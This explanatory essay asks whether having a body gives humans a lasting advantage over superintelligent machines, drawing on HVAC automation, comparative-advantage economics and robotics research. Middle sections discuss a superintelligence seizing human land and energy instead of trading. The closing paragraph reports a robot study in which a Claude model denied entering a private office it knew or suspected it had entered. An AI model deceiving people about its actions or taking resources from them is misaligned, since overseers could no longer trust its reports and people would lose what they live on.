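# Does having a body give humans an advantage over superintelligent machines?

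## What the question means

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day outperform people at every kind of mental work. Economists, roboticists, neuroscientists and philosophers have all asked whether having bodies would still give people an advantage, but they often mean different things by the question. Some have in mind skilful, low-cost manual labour. Others hold that thinking itself depends on having a living body, that people want other people around them, or that only a creature that can be hurt can be held responsible for what it does. The body may also be mostly a weakness.

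A leaking valve in an office building illustrates the question. Many large buildings warm the air for each room with a small heating coil controlled by a valve. If the valve leaks, the room overheats and its controls request cold air all day, so the central system overcools the air for everyone else. Software can already deal with part of this problem. *Can We Fix It Automatically?* (Lin, Pritoni and colleagues, 2020) describes a routine that detects such a room and sets the weight of its requests to zero, so that the central system ignores them. The valve still leaks, and Lin and colleagues write that mechanical faults can't be corrected automatically.

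Pritoni, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *From fault-detection to automated fault correction*, tested seven automated correction routines in four buildings. The routines reset schedules, temperature settings and control parameters. All other faults still went through the older workflow, in which a program finds the fault, a facility manager decides what to do, and other people go and repair the equipment.

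Suppose the diagnosis comes from a machine that is better at it than any heating engineer. No such machine exists yet. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, describes an early language model, GPT-3.5, whose accuracy on a standard set of heating and cooling faults rose from 29.5 percent to nearly 100 percent after extra training on examples. But the model needed separate training for other types of equipment, and none of the studies reports sustained use in working buildings. In the imagined building, the machine identifies the valve, the cause and the spare part within seconds, but someone still has to climb a ladder, shut off the water and change the valve.

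### The simple argument and its missing premise

The simple argument for a human advantage generalises from the person on the ladder:

1. Machines will surpass humans at thinking.
2. Some valuable things need a body.
3. Humans have bodies.
4. So humans will keep an advantage over machines.

Versions of this question come up in ordinary conversation. Alter (2026), in *should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?*, recalls one friend suggesting that children should train as plumbers because of AI, and another adding that the world would always need electricians.

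The argument is invalid as it stands, because an advantage is a comparison between two parties and the premises about bodies cover only humans. If changing a valve requires a body and humans have bodies, then humans meet one requirement for changing valves, but it doesn't follow that machines fail to meet it. The argument also needs a premise that machines will lack bodies, or that their bodies will be worse, more expensive or less wanted than human ones.

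Some machines already have bodies, so the question can't assume that machines will lack them. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) defines embodied AI as systems that perceive and act in the physical world through sensors and actuators, and its examples include self-driving vehicles, drones and humanoid robots. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, suggests that an advanced AI could have many bodies at once, including swarms of robots spread over large distances.

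The claims that machine bodies will be worse or cost more than human ones are forecasts about engineering and prices, and may hold only for a time. In *What's left for humans?*, the AI researcher Jason Wei says people have a "home-field advantage" in physical work because most physical tasks suit fingers and opposable thumbs, but he expects it to be temporary. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats embodied work as one of two shrinking areas where humans will keep a comparative advantage, and describes their long-term hold on both as precarious. The claim that machine bodies will be less wanted is about human taste, which better engineering may do little to change.

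The premise about thinking is also in some tension with the missing premise about bodies. A machine that surpasses humans at thinking surpasses them at thinking about motors, artificial skin and cheap manufacture. So the more firmly someone believes that machines will out-think people, the harder it should be to believe that robots will stay clumsy for long. This doesn't settle the matter, because factories take time to build and even a well-designed hand still has to be manufactured. But it suggests that the plumbing version of the argument is about how many years humans will keep their advantage.

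One could also try to repair the argument by reading "need a body" as "need a human body". The conclusion then follows much more easily, but it depends on a premise that the valve example doesn't support, because anything with the right grip and reach could change a valve. A defender of the argument would need other examples.

### Superintelligence and embodiment

A superintelligence is a machine, or group of machines, that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence would reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The weaker definition is enough to raise the question about bodies. Once a machine diagnoses faults better than the best heating engineer, it makes little difference to that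 engineer whether the machine would also outperform ten thousand engineers working together.

No existing system meets either definition, but machines advanced considerably in 2026, most visibly in mathematics. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). On October 6 the company posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (Retraction Watch, October 2026). Genewein and colleagues mention both achievements when they imagine a world where anyone could buy such work for a few dollars. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year,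 so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. Robots lag behind. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) cites a test in which an AI agent failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. But Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, find that robot-control programs have improved about ten times faster since June 2026 than before.

Embodiment means having a physical body through which one senses, acts and can be affected. A robot with cameras and a gripper is embodied in this sense, and so is a dog. A human advantage would therefore have to come from something about the living human body that other bodies lack, have less of, or provide at a higher price.

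### Four things "having a body" can mean

In the simplest sense, a body is a tool for lifting, gripping, squeezing behind a boiler and feeling whether a nut is tight. Kaufman (2026), in *Teleoperated Humans*, expects that in the near future computers will mostly act on the world by telling people what to do, because many movements that are hard for robots are very easy for people. He thinks heating and cooling technicians may be among the first to work this way, since they typically need no licence. The claims that physical work will keep paying and that AI systems will need people to do physical tasks for them both depend on the body's usefulness as a tool.

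A body may also shape the mind. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) sets out a strong version of this view, in which metabolic cost, physical limits and the coupling of sensation with movement are part of what intelligence is. In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, McNulty (2026) reports on a team of neuroscientists who think AI needs a sense of embodiment to reason better and more safely.

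Theories of embodied cognition hold that thinking depends on, or partly consists in, the workings of the body. If they are right, they cast doubt on the simple argument's premise that machines will surpass humans at thinking, at least for machines without bodies. A building's owner, for example, might see such a machine repeatedly misdiagnose faults. The theories bear much less on wages, because the body's influence on thinking would not create extra physical work for humans.

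Having a body can also mean being present to other people. Wei's examples are a teacher who remembers a pupil's name and a parent who gives support. An AI can remember any number of names and might well give better advice, but the pupil and the child would still be missing something. The claim that people will keep wanting and paying for other people's company and service rests on this kind of presence. The tenant of the overheated room probably doesn't mind who or what changes the valve, but may care very much who sits by their bed in a hospital.

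Lastly, a body can suffer and die. Stewart (2025) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that the difference between people and AI lies in a nervous system that can feel pain and joy, rather than in the brain. This vulnerability is the basis for the claim that only a mortal, feeling being can be answerable for anything. It is also the basis for the opposite worry, that the body is a liability, because the technician can fall off the ladder and the diagnostic program does not face that risk.

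Presence and vulnerability are different things, though they are easy to confuse. Wei does so in passing, remarking that the time someone spends on another person counts because the giver's life is finite. That may be true, but a person who lived forever could still be good company, and many animals suffer and die, which doesn't make people want them as teachers.

### Three kinds of advantage

"Advantage" needs the same treatment, because a body could be worth having in one way and worthless in another.

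A *productive* advantage concerns what people can make or do compared with machines at the same cost. People don't always have to be better than machines to have one, because the theorem of comparative advantage shows that a party who is worse at everything can still gain from trade.

Some evidence suggests that, for now, humans keep most of this advantage in physical work. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) had three language models rate how far AI could do the tasks of each occupation, on a 100-point scale, at successive stages of the technology. Between the stage before chatbots and the stage of AI agents, the score rose by 64.7 points for computer programmers, 9.5 for roofers and 9 for dishwashers. However, these are AI models' ratings of capability, and the last stage is a software agent. The scores show that a program without a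 body poses little threat to roofing, but they don't measure the effect a good roofing robot would have.

A *bargaining* advantage is the power people have when others cannot do without them. If the owners of the building have no other way to get the valve changed, the technician can name a price or refuse to come. A productive advantage does not always bring this power. Kaufman points out that in many skilled trades, lack of knowledge, more than lack of physical skill, keeps a random person off the street from doing the job. Once an AI supplies the knowledge, such as through a pair of glasses with a camera, human hands are still as useful, but any particular worker is easy to replace. People can also have bargaining power without a productive advantage. Where the law reserves a job for licensed humans, the licence holders have bargaining power even if a machine would do the work better.

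A *moral* advantage is a reason why humans matter, or matter in a way that machines don't. It doesn't bring income or the power to block decisions. An infant can have this advantage over an excavator, even though the excavator can do far more physical work. Stewart's argument concerns this kind of advantage, because it addresses whether AI might become a successor species with a rightful claim to lead. Someone could accept Stewart's answer and still expect every technician to lose their job.

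Productive and bargaining advantages generally come from using the body as a tool and from being physically present, while moral advantages come from being vulnerable. But people can also earn money from being vulnerable, for example if customers insist that a mortal human who can be held responsible sign for a repair.

### The equal-robot test

One way to sort all these claims is to ask whether the advantage would remain if a robot matched the human body in every function. A robot that had the technician's grip, balance, stamina and sense of touch, recovered from damage as readily, and fit through the same hatch could climb the ladder and change the valve.

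The test does not account for cost. A robot could match the technician in every function but cost more per hour, and the technician would then keep a productive advantage for as long as that difference lasted. Even after it disappeared, comparative advantage might leave some room for trade. Apart from these economic considerations, the body as a tool gives humans no advantage over such a robot.

If bodies shape minds, whether humans keep an advantage over a machine with a robot body depends on the theory of how that shaping works. The robot's body can shape its mind too, so humans stay ahead only if living tissue contributes something beyond the functions it performs. The advantage of having a human present seems more likely to survive. Wei notes that people enjoy watching Usain Bolt sprint although cars go much faster, and a pupil might similarly want a human teacher even if a robot taught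 just as well.

Pain is the hard case because it is unclear whether feeling pain counts as a function. If it does, the robot feels pain too. Humans then matter as much as they did before, but their pain is no longer a reason they matter more than the machine. If feeling pain is not a function, the robot could slip from the ladder, cry out and limp for a week as the technician would, without feeling any pain.

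## What comparative advantage proves

A robot that changes valves better than a technician won't necessarily put the technician out of work. If the robot's owner could earn far more by using it for something else, the owner may still prefer to pay a person to change the valves. Comparative advantage could therefore let people keep selling physical work even when machines do it better.

The economist David Ricardo gave the classic example of comparative advantage in 1817, in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. A certain amount of cloth takes 100 workers a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal. A certain amount of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, because it gets more of each from the same labour. But the countries differ in opportunity cost, which is what a producer gives up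 to make one more unit of something. The workers who make that amount of wine could instead make 1.2 times that amount of cloth in England, but only about 0.9 times in Portugal. So both countries can have more of both goods if Portugal concentrates on wine, England on cloth, and they trade. In a footnote, Ricardo applies the same reasoning to two men who can both make shoes and hats. One of them is 20 percent better at hats and 33 percent better at shoes, so he should make only shoes and leave the hats to the other.

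Ricardo assumes that capital mostly stays in its own country. In his example, England trades the product of 100 workers for the product of 80 in Portugal. That could not happen between London and Yorkshire, because investors would move their money to wherever it earned more. If they moved it abroad as readily, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would benefit from having both wine and cloth made in Portugal. But investors are reluctant to trust their wealth to a foreign government. They have no such reluctance about moving money from a firm that employs people to one that runs machines. English weavers could have followed the capital to Portugal, but a technician can't follow it to a firm that uses machines instead of people.

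Applying the theorem to people and machines also requires assuming that machine time is limited, that a repair is equally good whether a person or a machine makes it, that finding and instructing the other party takes no time or money, and that neither party can take what the other has without trading for it. Most of the dispute about AI is over these assumptions rather than the arithmetic.

### A repair or a report

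Suppose that in an hour a person can make one repair or write one report, while a machine with a robot body can make two repairs or write 1,000 reports. The machine is better at both. But the person could write only one report in the hour a repair takes, while the machine could write 500 in the half hour it needs. The person and the machine's owner therefore both gain if they trade a repair for any number of reports between 1 and 500. If they trade it for 100, the person gets 100 reports for an hour's work instead of 1, and the owner gives up 100 reports for the repair instead of 500.

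Suppose the robot body improves while everything else stays the same. At 1,000 repairs an hour, the machine gives up one report for each repair, just as the person does, and the gains from trade vanish. At 2,000 repairs an hour, the machine gives up only half a report for each repair. The person's comparative advantage then moves to reports, so the person should write reports and buy repairs from the machine.

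| Machine's repairs per hour (reports stay at 1,000) | Cost of a repair to the machine | Cost of a repair to the person | What the person sells | The most an hour's work can bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 reports | 1 report | Repairs | 500 reports |
| 1,000 | 1 report | 1 report | Nothing | No gain from trade |
| 2,000 | ½ report | 1 report | Reports | 2 repairs |

When the robot makes 2,000 repairs an hour, the person is selling desk work to a machine that is 1,000 times better at it. This doesn't show that human minds are good at writing reports, just as the earlier advantage in repairs didn't show that human hands are good at repairs. In both cases, the person sells the work in which the machine's lead is smaller.

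So having a body helps people in this kind of trade only while machines' lead over people is smaller in physical work than in mental work. The size of the physical lead doesn't matter by itself. If the machine's hourly output rose from 2 repairs to 2,000 and from 1,000 reports to a million, it would still give up 500 reports for each repair, and the range of possible prices would stay the same.

People don't yet depend on comparative advantage alone, because they are still better than machines at many physical jobs. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect this lead to shrink soon, as Wei does. But they point out that it will end completely only when machines are more efficient at every task worth paying for, which could take much longer than matching people at most of them.

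### What the theorem guarantees

A person who trades does no worse than they would by working alone with the same resources, because they can turn down any offer that would leave them worse off.

This guarantee depends on being able to turn offers down. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) describes an alternative history in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal and assigns everyone there to wine or cloth. The dictator would still want the efficient division of labour, so comparative advantage would still determine who made what, but the dictator would decide whether the Portuguese gained from it. In Ricardo's version, a country that dislikes the terms can go back to supplying itself, but a conquered country may have no alternative except death.

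The words "with the same resources" matter as well, because the person working alone needs tools, a workshop and electricity to make one repair an hour. If the person loses the workshop and can make only one repair in ten hours, the fallback of working alone is worth a tenth as much. Trade still can't make the person worse off than that fallback, but the theorem doesn't show that the person will keep the workshop.

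Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose a day's food and shelter cost as much as 20 reports, and the person can do one repair an hour for ten hours. At 100 reports per repair, the person earns 1,000 reports a day and is rich. At 1.5 reports per repair, the person earns 15 reports a day, which is more than the 10 they could produce alone but not enough to live on. Both parties benefit at either price, in the theorem's sense. The price they settle on depends on factors outside the theorem, such as how many people offer repairs and how badly the machines' owners need them. An otherwise optimistic article about human work on the economics site Econlib (May 2026) concedes that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains.

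### Smith's argument from scarce compute

An argument from the theorem to good wages needs a reason why machines' time will stay valuable. The best-known one comes from the economics writer Noah Smith. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task, but still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the great majority of people will have well-paid jobs. His example is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because an hour spent typing is an hour he can't spend on deals.

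For AI, the equivalent of the investor's limited time is compute, the computing power that AI systems run on. The amount of compute is finite at any moment, and human brains and muscles use none of it. Smith imagines that one unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment and would produce less doing anything else. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, but less than $1,200 if they swap. So the human should see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

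Many readers told Smith that compute would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. He replies that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. Using AI for ordinary jobs instead would then mean giving up more and more value.

That reply works only if the supply of machines can't keep up with demand. Suppose anyone can build and run another repair machine of the original kind for $1 an hour, including electricity and hardware. Competition between owners will then keep the price of machine time close to $1, however badly people want reports. The machine makes two repairs an hour, so nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents for one. The person can still buy 500 reports with 50 cents, which is the best exchange rate the theorem allows, but reports don't provide food or housing. If nobody could build more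 machines and an hour of machine time sold for $1,000, the same repair could earn the person up to $500. Smith's conclusion therefore depends on machine time staying expensive compared with food and housing.

Smith largely recognises this. In the full text of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he republished in 2026, he distinguishes limits that apply only to AI, such as compute, from limits that AI and people share, such as energy. If owners can turn more energy into more compute, they may bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. He gives two precedents for markets moving a necessity away from the people who lived nearest to it. Farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, and historians think that growing cash crops in India worsened a famine that killed millions in the late 1800s. He expects most governments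 to step in before AI starves anyone. In an introduction to the 2026 version, he says readers had mistaken a possibility for a guarantee, and that his argument can be read as a case for limiting data centres so that they never use too much of the land and energy people need.

Ricardo had a similar worry. In a later chapter of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he says he has changed his mind about machinery and now thinks it often harms workers. He describes a business owner who puts half his workers to building a machine. Afterwards the owner's profit is still £2,000 a year, but the money available for wages has fallen from £13,000 to £5,500. In another example, a farmer replaces fifty workers with horses because the workers' food would produce more if horses ate it. Ricardo thought that rising savings would eventually re-employ many such people, and he opposed discouraging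 machinery. But he clearly didn't believe that his theorem about trade protected workers from a replacement that needed the same food.

Whether compute will stay scarce is an empirical question, and Smith's evidence is suggestive at best. He cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Since energy prices haven't risen in the same way, he infers that something other than energy limits the supply of chips. Econlib argues from physics that today's transistors can shrink only about 140-fold before they reach the width of an atom, less than the 280-fold fall in the cost of running a GPT-3.5-level system between 2022 and 2024. But the 140-fold limit applies to length, and shrinking transistors that far in both dimensions would fit about 20,000 times as many on a chip. Companies can also build more chips without shrinking transistors.

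### Newman's objections

Steve Newman, who blogs about AI, replied to Smith within days. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024), he accepts the theorem but argues that it relies on simplifications that will fail once AI is better than people at everything.

One of these is that hiring someone takes no time or effort. For many jobs, Newman writes, an AI could finish the work in less time than it takes to explain the job to a person, even before counting the effort of finding that person and agreeing on a price. In the repair example, hiring the person at 100 reports per repair saves the machine 400 reports, or 24 minutes of its time. If finding, briefing and checking on the person takes longer than that, the machine should do the repair itself. Once robots make 100 repairs an hour, a repair takes the machine 36 seconds. Even if the person accepts the lowest worthwhile pay,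 the machine has only about half a minute to make all the arrangements. Trade could therefore stop well before robots reach the 1,000 repairs an hour at which the theorem's gains run out. However, a cheaper program could do some of this work, much as Kaufman expects AI to guide workers through camera glasses, so it need not all take up the expensive machine's time.

Differences in quality are a harder problem. Newman doubts that anyone would choose a human surgeon over an AI with a higher success rate, or a human van driver over an AI that drove more safely. People can make up for worse work by charging less, but only until they are working for free. In Smith's medical example, the AI's appointment is worth $1,000 and the human's is worth $200. While the compute costs $2,000, nobody books the AI. If the AI's price falls to $700, a patient who books it gains $300, which is more than the $200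 gained by seeing the human doctor for free. The same limit applies to physical work that uses up valuable materials or can damage them. If a person botches one repair in 20 and each botched repair destroys equipment worth 10,000 reports, the average loss is 500 reports per repair, which wipes out the whole gain from hiring the person in the original example.

Newman also thinks people may be unable to retrain fast enough to follow their comparative advantage as it changes. Smith raised this problem himself, imagining that medicine passes from humans to AI and back within a decade, by which time the medical schools have declined. Newman objects that Smith admits the problem without letting it affect his conclusion.

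The most serious objection is that machines can multiply. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It might pay people to maintain its servers, because steering repair robots would take time away from the search for primes. But they add that AIs probably won't run short of time as people do, since they can copy themselves and work in parallel. Copies still need hardware, so the argument again depends on how fast the supply of hardware can grow.

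Newman put this to Smith in emails later published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. He asked why a ruler who cared only about material wealth wouldn't spend everything on chip factories and stop feeding people. He argued that farmland could hold solar panels, and materials used to maintain houses could go into robots. Compute may be limited this year, he said, but in the long run the best investment would be whatever removed the limit. Smith answered that comparative advantage requires some limit that applies only to AI. Asked whether such a limit would last, he wrote, "I don't know; that depends on technological considerations." But he thought a single rule capping data centres' energy use would be enough to protect human jobs.

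By the end, Smith and Newman agreed on most points. They thought people should have plenty of work if nature limits how efficiently resources can be used to make and run AIs. A legal limit on data centres would have the same effect, and sharing out wealth, for instance by nationalising natural resources, would mean people didn't need the work. Without any of these, many people could become destitute, although Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced every human skill. They still disagreed about the facts, because Newman didn't expect a serious natural limit to appear.

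This is a large concession by the optimists. If the limit has to come from law, people keep their jobs because governments restrict the machines. The theorem explains how such a law would support wages, but gives no reason to expect any government to pass one.

### Why trade depends on property

Smith and Newman both assume that machines or their owners buy what they want, but a superintelligence might be able to take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this possibility in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. It responds to people who think superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. For a superintelligence collecting the rest, sparing that light would be like the billionaire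 Bernard Arnault giving up $77 of his $170 billion. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks, and that being rich doesn't make a person care about a stranger's project.

Yudkowsky doubts that humanity could secure its sunlight by trading with a superintelligence. In his Ricardo-style example, two countries trade hot dogs and buns, which cuts one country's labour from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. He agrees that both gain, but objects that the arithmetic assumes "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing", whatever resources it takes to keep the workers alive. A superintelligence that wanted people's services would have to leave them the land and sunlight they need to live. Trade would give it a reason to do so only if people used those resources to make something it valued more than what it could make with them itself, and Yudkowsky thinks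 it would be odd if they did.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* compares what an AI gains by trading with a person to what it gains by taking the person's energy. In its example, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used to make one. Taking those 10,000 joules would be worth a thousand times as much to the AI as the trade. Ricardo's theorem compares trading only with not trading, so it doesn't cover theft.

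A machine that becomes a better worker doesn't necessarily become safer. In the repair example, the person's prospects in trade improve as the machine gets better at reports, because the machine's time becomes more valuable. But the same improvement means the machine could do more with the person's electricity and workshop, so the gain from stealing them can grow along with the gain from trade.

Yudkowsky makes clear that his conclusion applies to superintelligences that don't care about people. It also assumes they would lose little by stealing. Salib and Goldstein use game theory to ask when trade would be worth more than attack. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 points once and ends the game, while each round of honest trade gives each side 3 points. After 1,667 rounds, trade has earned each side more points than an attack would have. They argue that for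 trade to work, AIs need legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, because otherwise humans could cheat them or confiscate their earnings.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the result is more fragile than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out discounting, the possibility that people and machines may value later rewards less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. That holds only when the discount is very small. If each round is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, trade adds up to at most 3,000 points, however many rounds are played, while attacking yields 5,000. They also acknowledge a more basic condition, that people must have something AIs want to keep buying, or the AIs will do best by seizing human resources. Property rights can therefore protect people's trade with machines only while people's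 work, or something else they offer, is worth buying.

Guive Assadi (2026) offers a way around that condition in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that AIs with property of their own would hesitate to rob humans, even after human labour had become worthless, because each AI would wonder whether it might be next. He compares this with Alaska, whose private and state wealth totals about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it all. Assadi thinks they hold back partly out of fellow feeling, but mainly because the economy would collapse if nobody trusted property any more.

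Assadi accepts that this argument fails if one AI becomes powerful enough to need nobody else, or if AIs can coordinate well enough to do without property rules. AIs might also settle on a rule that protects only AIs. The United States took the Cherokees' land, yet settlers stayed confident in their own titles, which suggests that a society can rob outsiders and keep its property system. Assadi answers that the removal made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. He expects AIs to join human institutions gradually, leaving no clear line between AIs and humans, and he puts the chance of a sudden, self-accelerating jump in AI software at 5 to 10 percent.

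If Assadi is right, people would be safe because of what they owned, regardless of what their bodies could do. A bedridden landlord would be as secure as a plumber who owned a house, while a plumber who owned nothing would still have to live on whatever repairs paid.

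## Physical skill and what robots can do

How long people stay ahead of machines at physical work depends on why movement has been so hard to automate, and on whether robots cannot do the work or can do it but cost too much.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could already match adults at intelligence tests and draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. Other writers later named this observation Moravec's paradox. It is usually stated as the claim that skills people find easy, such as grasping and walking, have been harder for machines than skills people find difficult, such as chess.

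Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly died. Humans inherited large areas of brain that do this work without conscious effort. Moravec estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it and wrongly assume that the task itself is hard because they struggle with it. He still expected robots to catch up with people within decades as computers became more powerful.

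This explanation's claim that how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate has held up well. Its claim that older skills should be harder to build into machines has done worse. Animals navigated rough ground long before any had hands, so by that logic navigation should be among the hardest skills to give a robot, and turning a key should be easier. Robots have developed in nearly the opposite order. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judge navigation the most mature ability of autonomous robots. Companies already run self-guiding machines in mines, under water and on city streets, but autonomous robots still perform most handling and assembly tasks only in the laboratory.

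Rivière and Denain attribute this largely to tolerance for error. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation carry over more reliably to the real world.

The paradox is still useful for forecasting. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, a US catalogue of occupations, on four features derived from the paradox: variation in performance, tacit knowledge, the abundance of data and gaps in existing algorithms. Management, science and engineering scored as most exposed to AI, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. But the index applies the theory without testing it, because if a task scores low for lack of data, that score can't also be evidence that exposure depends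 on data.

### From a camera image to a movement

Many of the most capable robots for handling objects now run on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movement. Suppose the instruction is to put a cup in the sink. A typical model works like this:

1. The robot's cameras take pictures. Software cuts each picture into small patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints.
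2. A network that has already learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures combines these lists, so that the word "cup" becomes linked to the patches that show one.
3. The network produces a short series of target positions for the arm and gripper, often covering about a second of movement. Some models produce the targets one after another, as a language model produces words. Others start with random numbers and refine them all together into a smooth path.
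4. Simpler control programs, which run many times faster than the network, adjust the motors to reach each target.
5. The cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the sink.

The network usually learns from recordings of people repeatedly steering the robot through a task by remote control. Training adjusts the network until its movements resemble those in the recordings.

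A well-known weakness of this way of learning is that the recordings mostly show a skilled operator doing the job correctly. If the gripper slightly misses the handle, the next picture looks unlike anything in the recordings, so the next movement is likely to be worse. Small risks also add up over long tasks. A robot that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 20-step task about 82 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of the time if it gets each step right 95 percent of the time. Being able to try again helps a great deal. Rivière and Denain rate bedroom tidying as close to practical use, even though the robot often fails on its first attempt, because the robotics company Physical Intelligence has shown its robots doing every part of the job, with some evidence that they can do it in new homes. Cooking is much further off, partly because a burnt meal can't be fixed.

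Robots also have trouble with things they haven't encountered before. Another of Physical Intelligence's robots unlocked a door and a lockbox with a key, but it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. Rivière and Denain consider the failure to transfer skills to new situations the main bottleneck in robotics, and they advise readers not to assume that a robot can transfer a skill unless someone has demonstrated that it can.

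### Data, touch and hands

A rival to Moravec's explanation is that robots lack training data. The internet contains an enormous amount of text, but nobody has a comparable record of grips, forces and joint angles. If so, broader training data should make robots better, especially in unfamiliar places, and to some extent it has. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model, adjusted for each task, with models trained on a single task each. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, the broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task. Physical Intelligence trained a tidying robot on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it did nearly as well as a model trained directly in those homes.

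The shortage of data would also explain why navigation came first, because simulators can produce unlimited practice at it. But data may not be the whole problem with precise work. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52 percent of the time across challenge tasks that included the key, with less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks. Nine hours may be too little, but more recordings from the same cameras may not help much if the job depends on feel.

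When a robot puts a key into a lock, its gripper often hides the place where the key meets the lock. A person can feel the key catch and wiggle it, which is much harder with numb fingers. The person who challenged robots to use a key called the task extremely hard, "especially without any force sensing". Yet a robot did open the lock, about five times slower than a person would. Another robot, built by ByteDance, threads laces through the eyelets of a shoe with 83 percent success, also at about a fifth of human speed. Poor touch therefore probably makes robots slower and less reliable at fine work, but doesn't prevent them from doing it.

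The remaining explanation is that robots have weak or expensive hands. Remote control can test this, because if a person steering the robot can finish a job that the robot can't finish alone, the hands are good enough and the software is the problem. Loki Robotics reports running cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, with remote operators taking over in many unusual cases, where the robot's body was presumably adequate. But the same robot can't tie up a rubbish bag even with an operator, because it has only one arm. Batteries are another physical limit. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, whereas a technician who has eaten breakfast can work all morning.

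On this evidence, scarce data and the small margin for error in handling objects explain more of robots' difficulty with physical tasks than the evolutionary age of human skills does. Touch and hands matter for particular jobs. These are all engineering problems, so a machine much better than people at engineering could work on them all.

### Language models that program robots

This has started to happen on a small scale. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic asked employees who weren't robotics experts to make a robot dog perform various tasks. The team that could use the company's language model, Claude, got more done than the team that couldn't. Claude couldn't do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, a newer version working alone was about 20 times faster than the fastest human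 team at every task the people had completed.

The comparison is between programmers, so it provides little evidence about dexterity. The newer model still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely, which was the point of the fetching task. Anthropic also notes that none of the tasks involved the harder, low-level parts of robot control.

Later results come closer to manual skill. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a November preprint in which Claude helped researchers develop programs for a robot with two arms and three cameras. The robot then ran eight tasks 30 times each without Claude and succeeded 92 percent of the time. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which OpenAI's general-purpose model Astra beat the best specialised robot models at handling objects.

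These results are some evidence against the data explanation. Nobody built Claude or Astra specifically for robots. If they can still control robot arms well, part of what looked like a lack of movement data was a lack of good programming and planning. This matters for superintelligence because programming and planning are mental work. Yang, Goh and colleagues' finding that robot-control programs have improved about ten times faster since June 2026 supports the same conclusion.

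However, general models still misread their surroundings. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, both as written scenarios and in simulations where the models controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios. In the simulations, one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 runs out of 100. A larger one denied having entered a private office, despite knowing or suspecting that it had, in 62 runs out of 100. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't carry over to real homes, but the results show that a model can know the right thing to do and still fail to recognise what is in front of it.

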